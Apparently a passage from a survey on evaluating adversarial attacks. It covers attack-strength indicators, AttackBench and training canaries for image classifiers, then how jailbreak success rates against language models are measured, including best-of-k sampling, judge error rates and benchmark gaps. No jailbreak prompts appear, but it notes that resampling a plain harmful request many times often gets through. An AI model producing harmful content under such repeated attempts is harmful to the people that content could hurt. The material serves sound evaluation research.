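| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or the software cannot compute it | Use a simpler substitute for the faulty component when computing gradients |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10 percent, on average, at random points very close to the input | Average the loss over many nearby points |
| Silent success | The search passed through an adversarial example but returned a harmless point | Return the best point found |
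| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps account for at least 1 percent of the total improvement | Take more steps or longer ones |
| Transfer failure | The perturbation fools a stand-in for the model but not the model itself | Adapt the attack to the whole defence |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the radius | Change the attack's objective |

Incomplete optimisation, like high drift, is a sign that a longer search may succeed. If an attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation radius, that is especially clear evidence of a problem with the attack, because the perturbation set then contains images of every class and an adversarial example certainly exists.

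Pintor and her co-authors found silent success, a programming error, in the PGD code of four widely used libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. Evaluations that relied on this code may have counted predictions as robust even though the attack had flipped them.

The researchers repeated the original evaluations of seven defences on 100 images each, and then fixed the problems that the indicators had revealed:

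| Defence | Warning signs | Robust accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% |
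| Detector based on local stability | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 3% |

None of the indicators flagged a problem for two networks with sound evaluations. However, the researchers already knew that most of the seven evaluations were flawed, so the table doesn't show how many unknown problems the indicators would catch. The exception was deep neural rejection, which nobody had broken before. Four of the paper's authors had helped design it.

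The indicators also helped distinguish good attacks from bad ones. Against defensive distillation, AutoPGD left a robust accuracy of 99 percent when it maximised cross-entropy and 0 percent when it used the scale-free ratio of logits. Against the detector based on local stability, cross-entropy left 3 percent and the logit ratio left 68 percent. The unconstrained-failure indicator flagged the weaker version in both cases.

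An alarm does not prove that the attack missed an adversarial example within the permitted radius. Pintor and her co-authors ran both versions of AutoPGD on six further published models, and the unconstrained-failure indicator raised an alarm for all six. They conclude that these evaluations are unreliable. But five of the models came from RobustBench, and later attacks did not lower the CIFAR-10 robust accuracy of any of these five by more than 0.13 percentage points. The searches may have got stuck only far from the original images, which would not affect the result at a small radius.

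The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that an attack is strong. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none. For example, a check for incomplete optimisation might well have raised no alarm for PRBCD, a gradient attack on graphs, even though evolutionary search did far more damage at the same radius.

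### Comparison with the best known attacks

If another attack flips predictions that the evaluator's attack missed, the evaluator's attack was too weak. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks in this way, using five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet classifiers.

The benchmark limits each attack to 2,000 passes through the classifier per image. An ordinary gradient step uses a forward pass to compute the class scores and a backward pass to compute the gradient, so the limit allows about 1,000 steps. The benchmark counts the passes, stops the attack at the limit and keeps the smallest successful perturbation found. This also corrects for silent success, in which an attack finds a successful perturbation but returns an unsuccessful one.

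For each image, the researchers then took the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks had found. These minimum distances give a best-known robust accuracy curve, which shows the accuracy that remains at each radius if the evaluator may use a different attack for each image. Let c be the classifier's clean accuracy and R the radius at which the best-known curve reaches zero. If A is the area under one attack's curve up to R, and A\* is the area under the best-known curve, then

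optimality = (cR − A) / (cR − A\*).

Suppose a classifier labels four images correctly, and the smallest known perturbations that flip them have sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4. An attack finds perturbations of sizes 2, 2 and 4 for the first three images and fails on the last. Here c = 1 and R = 4. The area under each curve equals the average perturbation size, with a failure counted as 4, so A = 3 and A\* = 2.5. The attack's optimality is (4 − 3) / (4 − 2.5), or 67 percent. At a radius of 3, its success rate is 50 percent, compared with 75 percent for the smallest known perturbations.

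An attack's overall score is its average optimality across the classifiers for a dataset. On CIFAR-10 with a limit on the change to each pixel, a version of AutoPGD that targets several wrong classes in turn had the highest score, 97.6 percent, while FGSM scored 62.9 percent. No attack reached 100 percent in any category, so combining attacks always found some smaller perturbations than any one attack did. Nearly all of the best attacks set their step size independently of the gradient's size, and none of the top-ranked ones used a fixed step size.

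Different implementations of the same attack sometimes had very different scores. When the radius limited the total change across all pixels, AutoPGD scored 90.9 percent on CIFAR-10 with its designers' code but only 26 percent with the version in ART. The ART version used five random starts instead of one, so it used up its passes at larger radii before trying smaller ones. On ImageNet with a limit on each pixel, AutoPGD scored 97 percent in the AdvLib library and 39.1 percent with its designers' code. AdvLib used the scale-free ratio by default, while the designers' code used cross-entropy.

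Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors. One attack crashed unless its starting points fooled the classifier on every image. Another failed on certain class labels, and a third crashed while returning perturbations to the permitted set. Some code computed two gradients where one was enough, which used up the limit faster. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) concludes that practitioners should check an attack's code carefully before using it to judge a model.

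An attack's score with default settings and a fixed limit applies only to that particular implementation. The attack might be stronger with better settings or more computation, so an evaluator who wants to judge a model rather than rank attacks may need to allow more than 2,000 passes.

### 576 combinations

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) splits eight existing attacks into interchangeable parts and recombines them. The parts are four loss functions, three ways of weighting the gradient, three measures of perturbation size, four optimisers, and two optional features, a random starting point and a change of variables that keeps inputs in range. Combining these choices gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, of which 568 were new.

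The researchers ran all 576 attacks on seven datasets, including handwritten digits, network traffic and malware. For each attack, they plotted the classifier's accuracy against perturbation size, or against a measure that also included computing time. The lower envelope of these curves is the lowest accuracy any attack reached at each point on the horizontal axis. An attack ranks higher if the area between its curve and the envelope is smaller.

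None of the 576 attacks was best at every cost. Rankings could also change completely between models. When the cost was the Euclidean size of the perturbation, the ten best attacks on an ordinary network for handwritten digits had a median rank of 445 on an adversarially trained one. An attack's good results on one network are therefore poor evidence that it will work well on another.

This envelope is a lower standard than AttackBench's best-known curve because it uses a single attack for all images at each level of compute, instead of the best attack for each image. If two attacks that use equal compute each flip 360 predictions and together flip 520, as in the earlier example, the total is 360 under the envelope and 520 under AttackBench's method.

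Even the best result found by any attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, since all the attacks may miss the same adversarial examples, especially if they are built from the same parts. An attack would get an optimality score of 100 percent if no other attack in the collection found a smaller perturbation, even if smaller ones existed. Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking is relative to the attacks they considered, not to provably worst-case examples.

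### Canaries in the training data

In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) keep the attack fixed and look for inputs on which a defence is especially weak. Their canaries are training images with deliberately wrong labels.

They first train a reference network on the original data. For each training image x, they compute the logit margin m(x) between the true class and the runner-up, and estimate how low it could fall within the radius r:

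estimated worst margin = m(x) − r · ‖∇m(x)‖₁.

The last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The 1 percent of images with the lowest estimates (500 for CIFAR-10) are each relabeled as their runner-up class, and the defended network is trained on the altered data. The network does not learn the wrong label for some of these canaries. For the rest, a 20-step PGD attack is used to search for a perturbation within a radius of 8/255 that restores the true label. The recovery rate is the share of learned canaries on which the attack succeeds.

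Jung and Szyller tested three versions of adversarial training: the standard method by Mądry and colleagues; MART, which emphasises difficult examples; and TRADES, which balances accuracy against robustness.

| Training method | Attack success rate on test images | Canaries learned | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

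The success rates on ordinary test images differ by about 3 points, but the recovery rates differ by 27 points. The attack also recovered many canaries without using the full radius. With standard adversarial training, it recovered 61.13 percent of the learned canaries within 4/255. The researchers conclude that average success rates don't reveal serious weaknesses.

The recovery rate probably exaggerates how weak a defence is on real inputs. The attack recovers a canary by moving the network's prediction from the planted wrong label to the right one, so the result is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. The network has also seen many correctly labelled images of the canary's true class, which may make the planted label easy to undo. When Jung and Szyller chose both the images and the wrong labels at random for TRADES, the recovery rate was still 52.27 percent, so much of the difference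 between the recovery rate and the ordinary success rate seems to come from the wrong labels rather than the selection of vulnerable images.

The recovery rate is not a good basis for ranking defences either. TRADES had the lowest recovery rate, but also the highest ordinary success rate and the lowest robust accuracy of the three. The groups of learned canaries also differ, since the network learned 490 of the 500 canaries with TRADES and only 337 with standard training.

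With randomised smoothing, the average certified radius was smaller for canaries (0.061) than for ordinary images (0.449). The attack never restored a true label within a certified radius, so Jung and Szyller found no evidence that any certificate was wrong.

### What the four methods reveal about attack power

The planted-example test is the only one of the four that measures attack power directly, because the evaluator knows that every prediction is non-robust. But it measures power against an altered network, and the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence shows that power against the original can be much lower. The indicators test the attack on the original network and often suggest how to improve it, but they do not quantify its power.

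Comparing an attack with the best known attacks gives an upper limit on its power against the actual model. For AutoAttack against Ensemble Everything Everywhere, that limit is 35 percent. An attack's true power could be much lower if the other attacks also missed many adversarial examples.

Canaries give a lower limit on an attack's power, but only for the planted images. Power is the share of non-robust predictions that the attack succeeds on, so it is at least the success rate, which divides the same successes by all the predictions attacked. PGD's recovery rate of 91.10 percent therefore means that it found a suitable perturbation for at least 91.10 percent of the learned canaries that had one. On ordinary test images, its success rate guarantees a power of only 36.82 percent. The canaries do not raise this limit, because an attack that works well on easy cases may miss most of the difficult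 ones.

To treat surviving predictions as robust, an evaluator needs a high lower limit for ordinary inputs, and none of the four methods provides one. Certificates can raise that limit by reducing the number of predictions that could be non-robust.

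## Attack success rates for language models

Successful attacks are harder to confirm against language models that write free text than against image classifiers. Anyone can check that an attack flips a classifier's label by running the classifier again, but someone has to decide whether a language model's response is harmful, and the same prompt may get a harmless response the next time. Most of the research concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it would normally refuse, such as instructions for a crime.

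### What changes when the output is text

Robustness means a correct answer on every member of the perturbation set, but for jailbreaks that set has no natural boundary. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that limits on pixel changes made sense because the right label depends on the image. Replacing a cat with a dog changes the right label, so it is not an interesting attack. A language model, however, should never give harmful instructions, whatever the prompt, so researchers almost always let a jailbreak use any text, which leaves no radius to report. Some prompts also produce harmful text without revealing a new weakness, such as a request to repeat a harmful passage, and researchers have no agreed rule for excluding them.

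Language models also usually choose each word at random from a probability distribution. A prompt therefore has a probability of getting a harmful response, rather than a fixed label. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable word, and higher settings give unlikely words a better chance.

A judge then decides which responses count as successes. Early judges only checked responses for typical refusal phrases, but most evaluators now use another language model as the judge.

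There is no standard classification margin for a whole harmful response. The model scores every possible next word, but harmfulness depends on the complete text, and countless different texts would be harmful. Researchers sometimes use the probability that a response opens by agreeing to help as a substitute, but a response can open that way and contain nothing harmful.

Some judges do give graded scores. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used the scoring rule from a benchmark called StrongREJECT. The judge rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) a response is, each from 1 to 5, and sets r to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise:

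score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8.

Every refusal scores zero, however close the model came to complying, whereas a margin would measure that closeness. The probability of a harmful response is more informative than this score, since a prompt that works once in ten tries is closer to reliable success than one that works once in 1,000. But estimating such small probabilities requires sampling many responses.

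### What a success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues, treats a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a medical trial estimates survival among patients in general. A threat model defines this probability. It specifies

- a success criterion s, which gives the correct verdict on every response
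- a distribution of harmful requests that the evaluator cares about
- the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's knowledge and resources.

For a single try, the quantity of interest is

α = P(s = 1 for the response to a request drawn from the distribution).

The evaluator cannot observe α directly. An experiment replaces the criterion with a judge and the distribution with a finite list of requests.

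Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing. A trial that compared three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another would fail this condition. The second, measurement validity, requires that each success rate accurately measure its underlying probability. Testing more requests reduces random error but does not fix a violation of either condition.

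Attack success rates often can't be compared meaningfully because evaluators combine results differently. If an attack can rewrite each request in several ways, one evaluator might count a request as a success if any rewriting works, while another might report the success rate of the single rewriting that works best across all requests. The first figure is never lower than the second, for the same reason that a perfect local attack flips at least as many predictions as a global one. One published study used the name "Top-1" for the first figure, and another used it for the second.

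### Any of k tries

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.01, this is 1 percent for one try and 98 percent for 392 tries. The number 392 comes from a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89 percent for their own method and 31 percent for an older one, on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. Their method chose the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the older one got a single response. The two percentages are therefore weak evidence of which method is more effective.

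Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 requests, collecting 49 responses to each request at every sampling setting. The success rate for a single try stayed around 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries increased with temperature.

The two rates can diverge because the second depends on how success is spread over the requests. In this invented example, both settings have the same single-try rate:

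| Setting | Success probability of each request | One try | Any of 49 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 100% for 20 requests, 0% for 80 | 20% | 20% |
| High temperature | 80% for 20 requests, 5% for 80 | 20% | 94% |

The real data showed a similar shift. At higher temperatures, a single try became less likely to succeed for many requests, but more requests had a success probability slightly above zero, and 49 tries were often enough for at least one to succeed.

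Repeating an unmodified request can work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to the smaller Llama 2 chat model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83 percent got at least one response that the judge counted as a success. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods had reported 88 percent for the best method on this model and less than 60 percent for most of the others. That study also allowed the attacks about 50 tries, but its baseline was a single response to each unmodified request. The two studies used different judges, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

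Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at an ordinary temperature. When the same small Llama 2 model answered 50 unmodified requests once each, their language-model judge found no successes. When the model answered each request 100 times, the judge found at least one success for 50 percent of the requests, and an informal check by hand gave about 42 percent.

The number of tries can also change which attack looks better. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack succeeded 64 percent of the time on Vicuna, another open model, and a second succeeded 32 percent of the time. When the researchers gave the first attack fewer tries and the second more, the first succeeded 16 percent of the time and the second 66 percent. But they also gave the first attack fewer starting points, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

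Running thousands of tries per request is slow. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) fits a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the requests' success probabilities and uses the fit to predict the success rate after many tries from the results of a few. With parameters 1 and 4, for example, the predicted rate after N tries is N/(N + 4), or 20 percent for one try, 71 percent for ten and 96 percent for 100. The prediction depends heavily on how well the curve fits the requests that almost never succeed, and a small sample contains little information about those.

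The right k depends on the purpose. A large k is appropriate when an attacker can keep asking without penalty, and a small k when the service suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests.

### Requiring every try to succeed

An evaluator can also require that all k tries succeed. If a prompt works half the time, ten tries have a 99.9 percent chance of producing at least one success but only a 0.1 percent chance of all succeeding.

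In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) applied this rule to the judge's verdicts. They tested four attacks on five models ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, and the highest fell from 96 to 80 percent. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

The fall came entirely from randomness in the judge. With the judge's temperature set to zero, requiring ten "harmful" verdicts gave the same success rates as requiring one. At a temperature of 1, the rate for one attack under the ten-verdict rule was 32 percent, compared with 86 percent at zero. Suppose seven of ten responses are clearly harmful and the judge flags each of the other three half the time. A single round of verdicts could then give any rate from 70 to 100 percent, while the ten-verdict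 rule would almost always give 70.

These results show that a single verdict from a judge with a nonzero temperature is unreliable, but not that the jailbreaks work only occasionally. A judge with a temperature of zero can also be wrong, since it can make the same mistake ten times.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags. If each request gets one response, the expected success rate is

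measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable models can get different scores. In their example, α is 50 percent for both models and the judge correctly judges about 80 percent of each model's responses, but the measured rates are 46 and 60 percent. The judge has a TPR of 76 percent and an FPR of 16 percent on the first model, and 90 and 30 percent on the second, so reporting only its overall accuracy is not enough.

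The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested one family of attacks on three models, with 50 requests each. A judge that looked for refusal phrases counted 144 successes out of 150, or 96.0 percent, while a language model following the StrongREJECT rule counted four, or 2.7 percent. The attacks ranked first of eight under the refusal-phrase judge and last under the language-model judge. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 only restated the request in English, which is neither a refusal nor an answer. They did not systematically check the language-model judge against human labels, so its figure may be wrong too.

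False positives accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless responses and its errors are independent, 50 harmless responses to a request have a 39.5 percent chance of producing at least one false success. Even if the judge wrongly flagged only 1 in 10,000 harmless responses, an attack that tried 10,000 variants of a request and got only harmless responses would have a 63 percent chance of at least one false success.

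*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), whose authors include Günnemann, measured this problem with more than 6,000 human labels. The researchers ran five attacks on four models and used one judge to pick out responses that looked harmful. People then rated these responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. On a sample that was half harmful and half harmless, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. One judge's accuracy was 45 percent on one model's responses to unmodified requests and 58 percent on another's.

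The sample contained only responses that the first judge had already flagged, so it left out most of the obvious refusals. The near-chance accuracy on these difficult cases probably understates how well the judges do on all responses. But a measured success rate counts every flagged response as a success, so errors among those responses are especially damaging.

The researchers corrected the success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, the attack that had looked most successful became the least successful. That attack tries each request up to 10,000 times, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. The correction accounts for false positives but not for harmful responses that the judge missed, because people labelled only the responses it had flagged.

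The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged responses to each request. If 30 percent of flagged responses are truly harmful and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five is harmful is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. Using several judges helps less, because they tend to fail on the same responses. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

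The requests can also be faulty. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from the study of 17 jailbreak methods. By their reading of OpenAI's usage policy, one was clearly prohibited, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Answering an acceptable request is not a failure, much as a graph classifier is right to change its label when the correct label has changed.

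### Errors in both directions

For classifiers with fixed outputs and valid successes, a measured success rate can only understate vulnerability. That guarantee no longer holds automatically for language models, because missed attacks lower the rate while false positives raise it. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 requests, giving the model one response to each, and the judge catches 90 percent of harmful responses:

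| Requests on which some attack would work | Real successes of this attack | Measured rate, FPR 5% | Measured rate, FPR 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 22% | 42% |
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 30% |

In the first row, the true vulnerability is 40 percent. The measured rate is far too low with the better judge and slightly too high with the worse one, where the two errors happen to nearly cancel. In the second row, no attack could succeed, but the measured rate with the worse judge would be 30 percent.

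An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them by solving the formula for α:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the 42 percent in the table, this gives (0.42 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 20 percent, which is the attack's real success rate. Apart from sampling error, the corrected rate is again a lower limit on vulnerability. The correction requires error rates measured on the same model and attack, since they can differ for others. Checking every flagged response by hand also gives a rate that is a lower limit.

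Even with a perfect judge, a weak attack can make a model look safer than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that defences with low reported attack success rates did much worse against adaptive attacks. Rando and colleagues observed that human experts still found worse failures than automated searches, so a low rate from an automated attack was weak evidence of safety.

### Attacked and unattacked requests

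Evaluators can separate an attack's effect from a model's ordinary failures by testing the same requests with and without the attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, did this for eight models whose weights are public. MLCommons is an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The researchers chose 24 requests for each of 11 kinds of harm and submitted them both unmodified and transformed by known jailbreaks. They define

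resilience gap = share of acceptable responses without attack − share under attack.

On average, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08 percent without attack to 18.65 percent under attack, a resilience gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap was about 21 points for the three smaller models. For requests about violent crime, the share rose from 1.56 to 16.67 percent, which was the largest increase even though the rate without attack was one of the lowest. The success rate under attack would not show this difference on its own, because it was between about 15 and 23 percent for all 11 kinds of harm.

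The 18.65 percent figure is an average over attacks, not the share of requests on which at least one attack worked. That share is presumably much higher, since the most effective category of attack alone averaged 35.7 percent. Both rates also depend on which requests are used. Maple and colleagues first tested requests on 12 models, kept only those that drew an unsafe response from at least two, and favoured those that most models handled safely.

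An earlier version of the benchmark reported a gap of 19.8 points. The newer version used different models, requests, attacks and judges, so the decline to 7.57 does not show that models became safer. The comparison lacks what Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence.

Pairing removes some of the judge's error. If the judge has the same error rates with and without the attack, subtracting the two measured rates gives

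measured gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap.

If the judge's error rates are the same with and without the attack, its errors make a real gap look smaller but cannot create one where none exists. But attacked prompts often lead to unusual responses that are harder to judge. Suppose the true rate of unsafe responses is 10 percent in both conditions and the judge catches 83.6 percent of them. If its false-positive rate is 3 percent without the attack and 11 percent with it, the measured rates are 11.1 and 18.3 percent. These are close to the published averages, even though the attack in this example has no effect.

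Maple and colleagues measured their judge's errors on 859 responses labelled by people. The judge missed 16.4 percent of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9 percent of safe ones. These error rates cannot apply to the whole benchmark, because the measured attack success rate would then be at least 37.9 percent even if every response were safe, and the published averages are less than half that. Readers therefore cannot use the error rates to correct the published results. The labelled responses were probably harder to judge than most in the benchmark.

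Three of the five larger models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, or failed to understand the transformed requests. The judge may also have failed to understand some of their responses. The benchmark's data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would indicate robustness.
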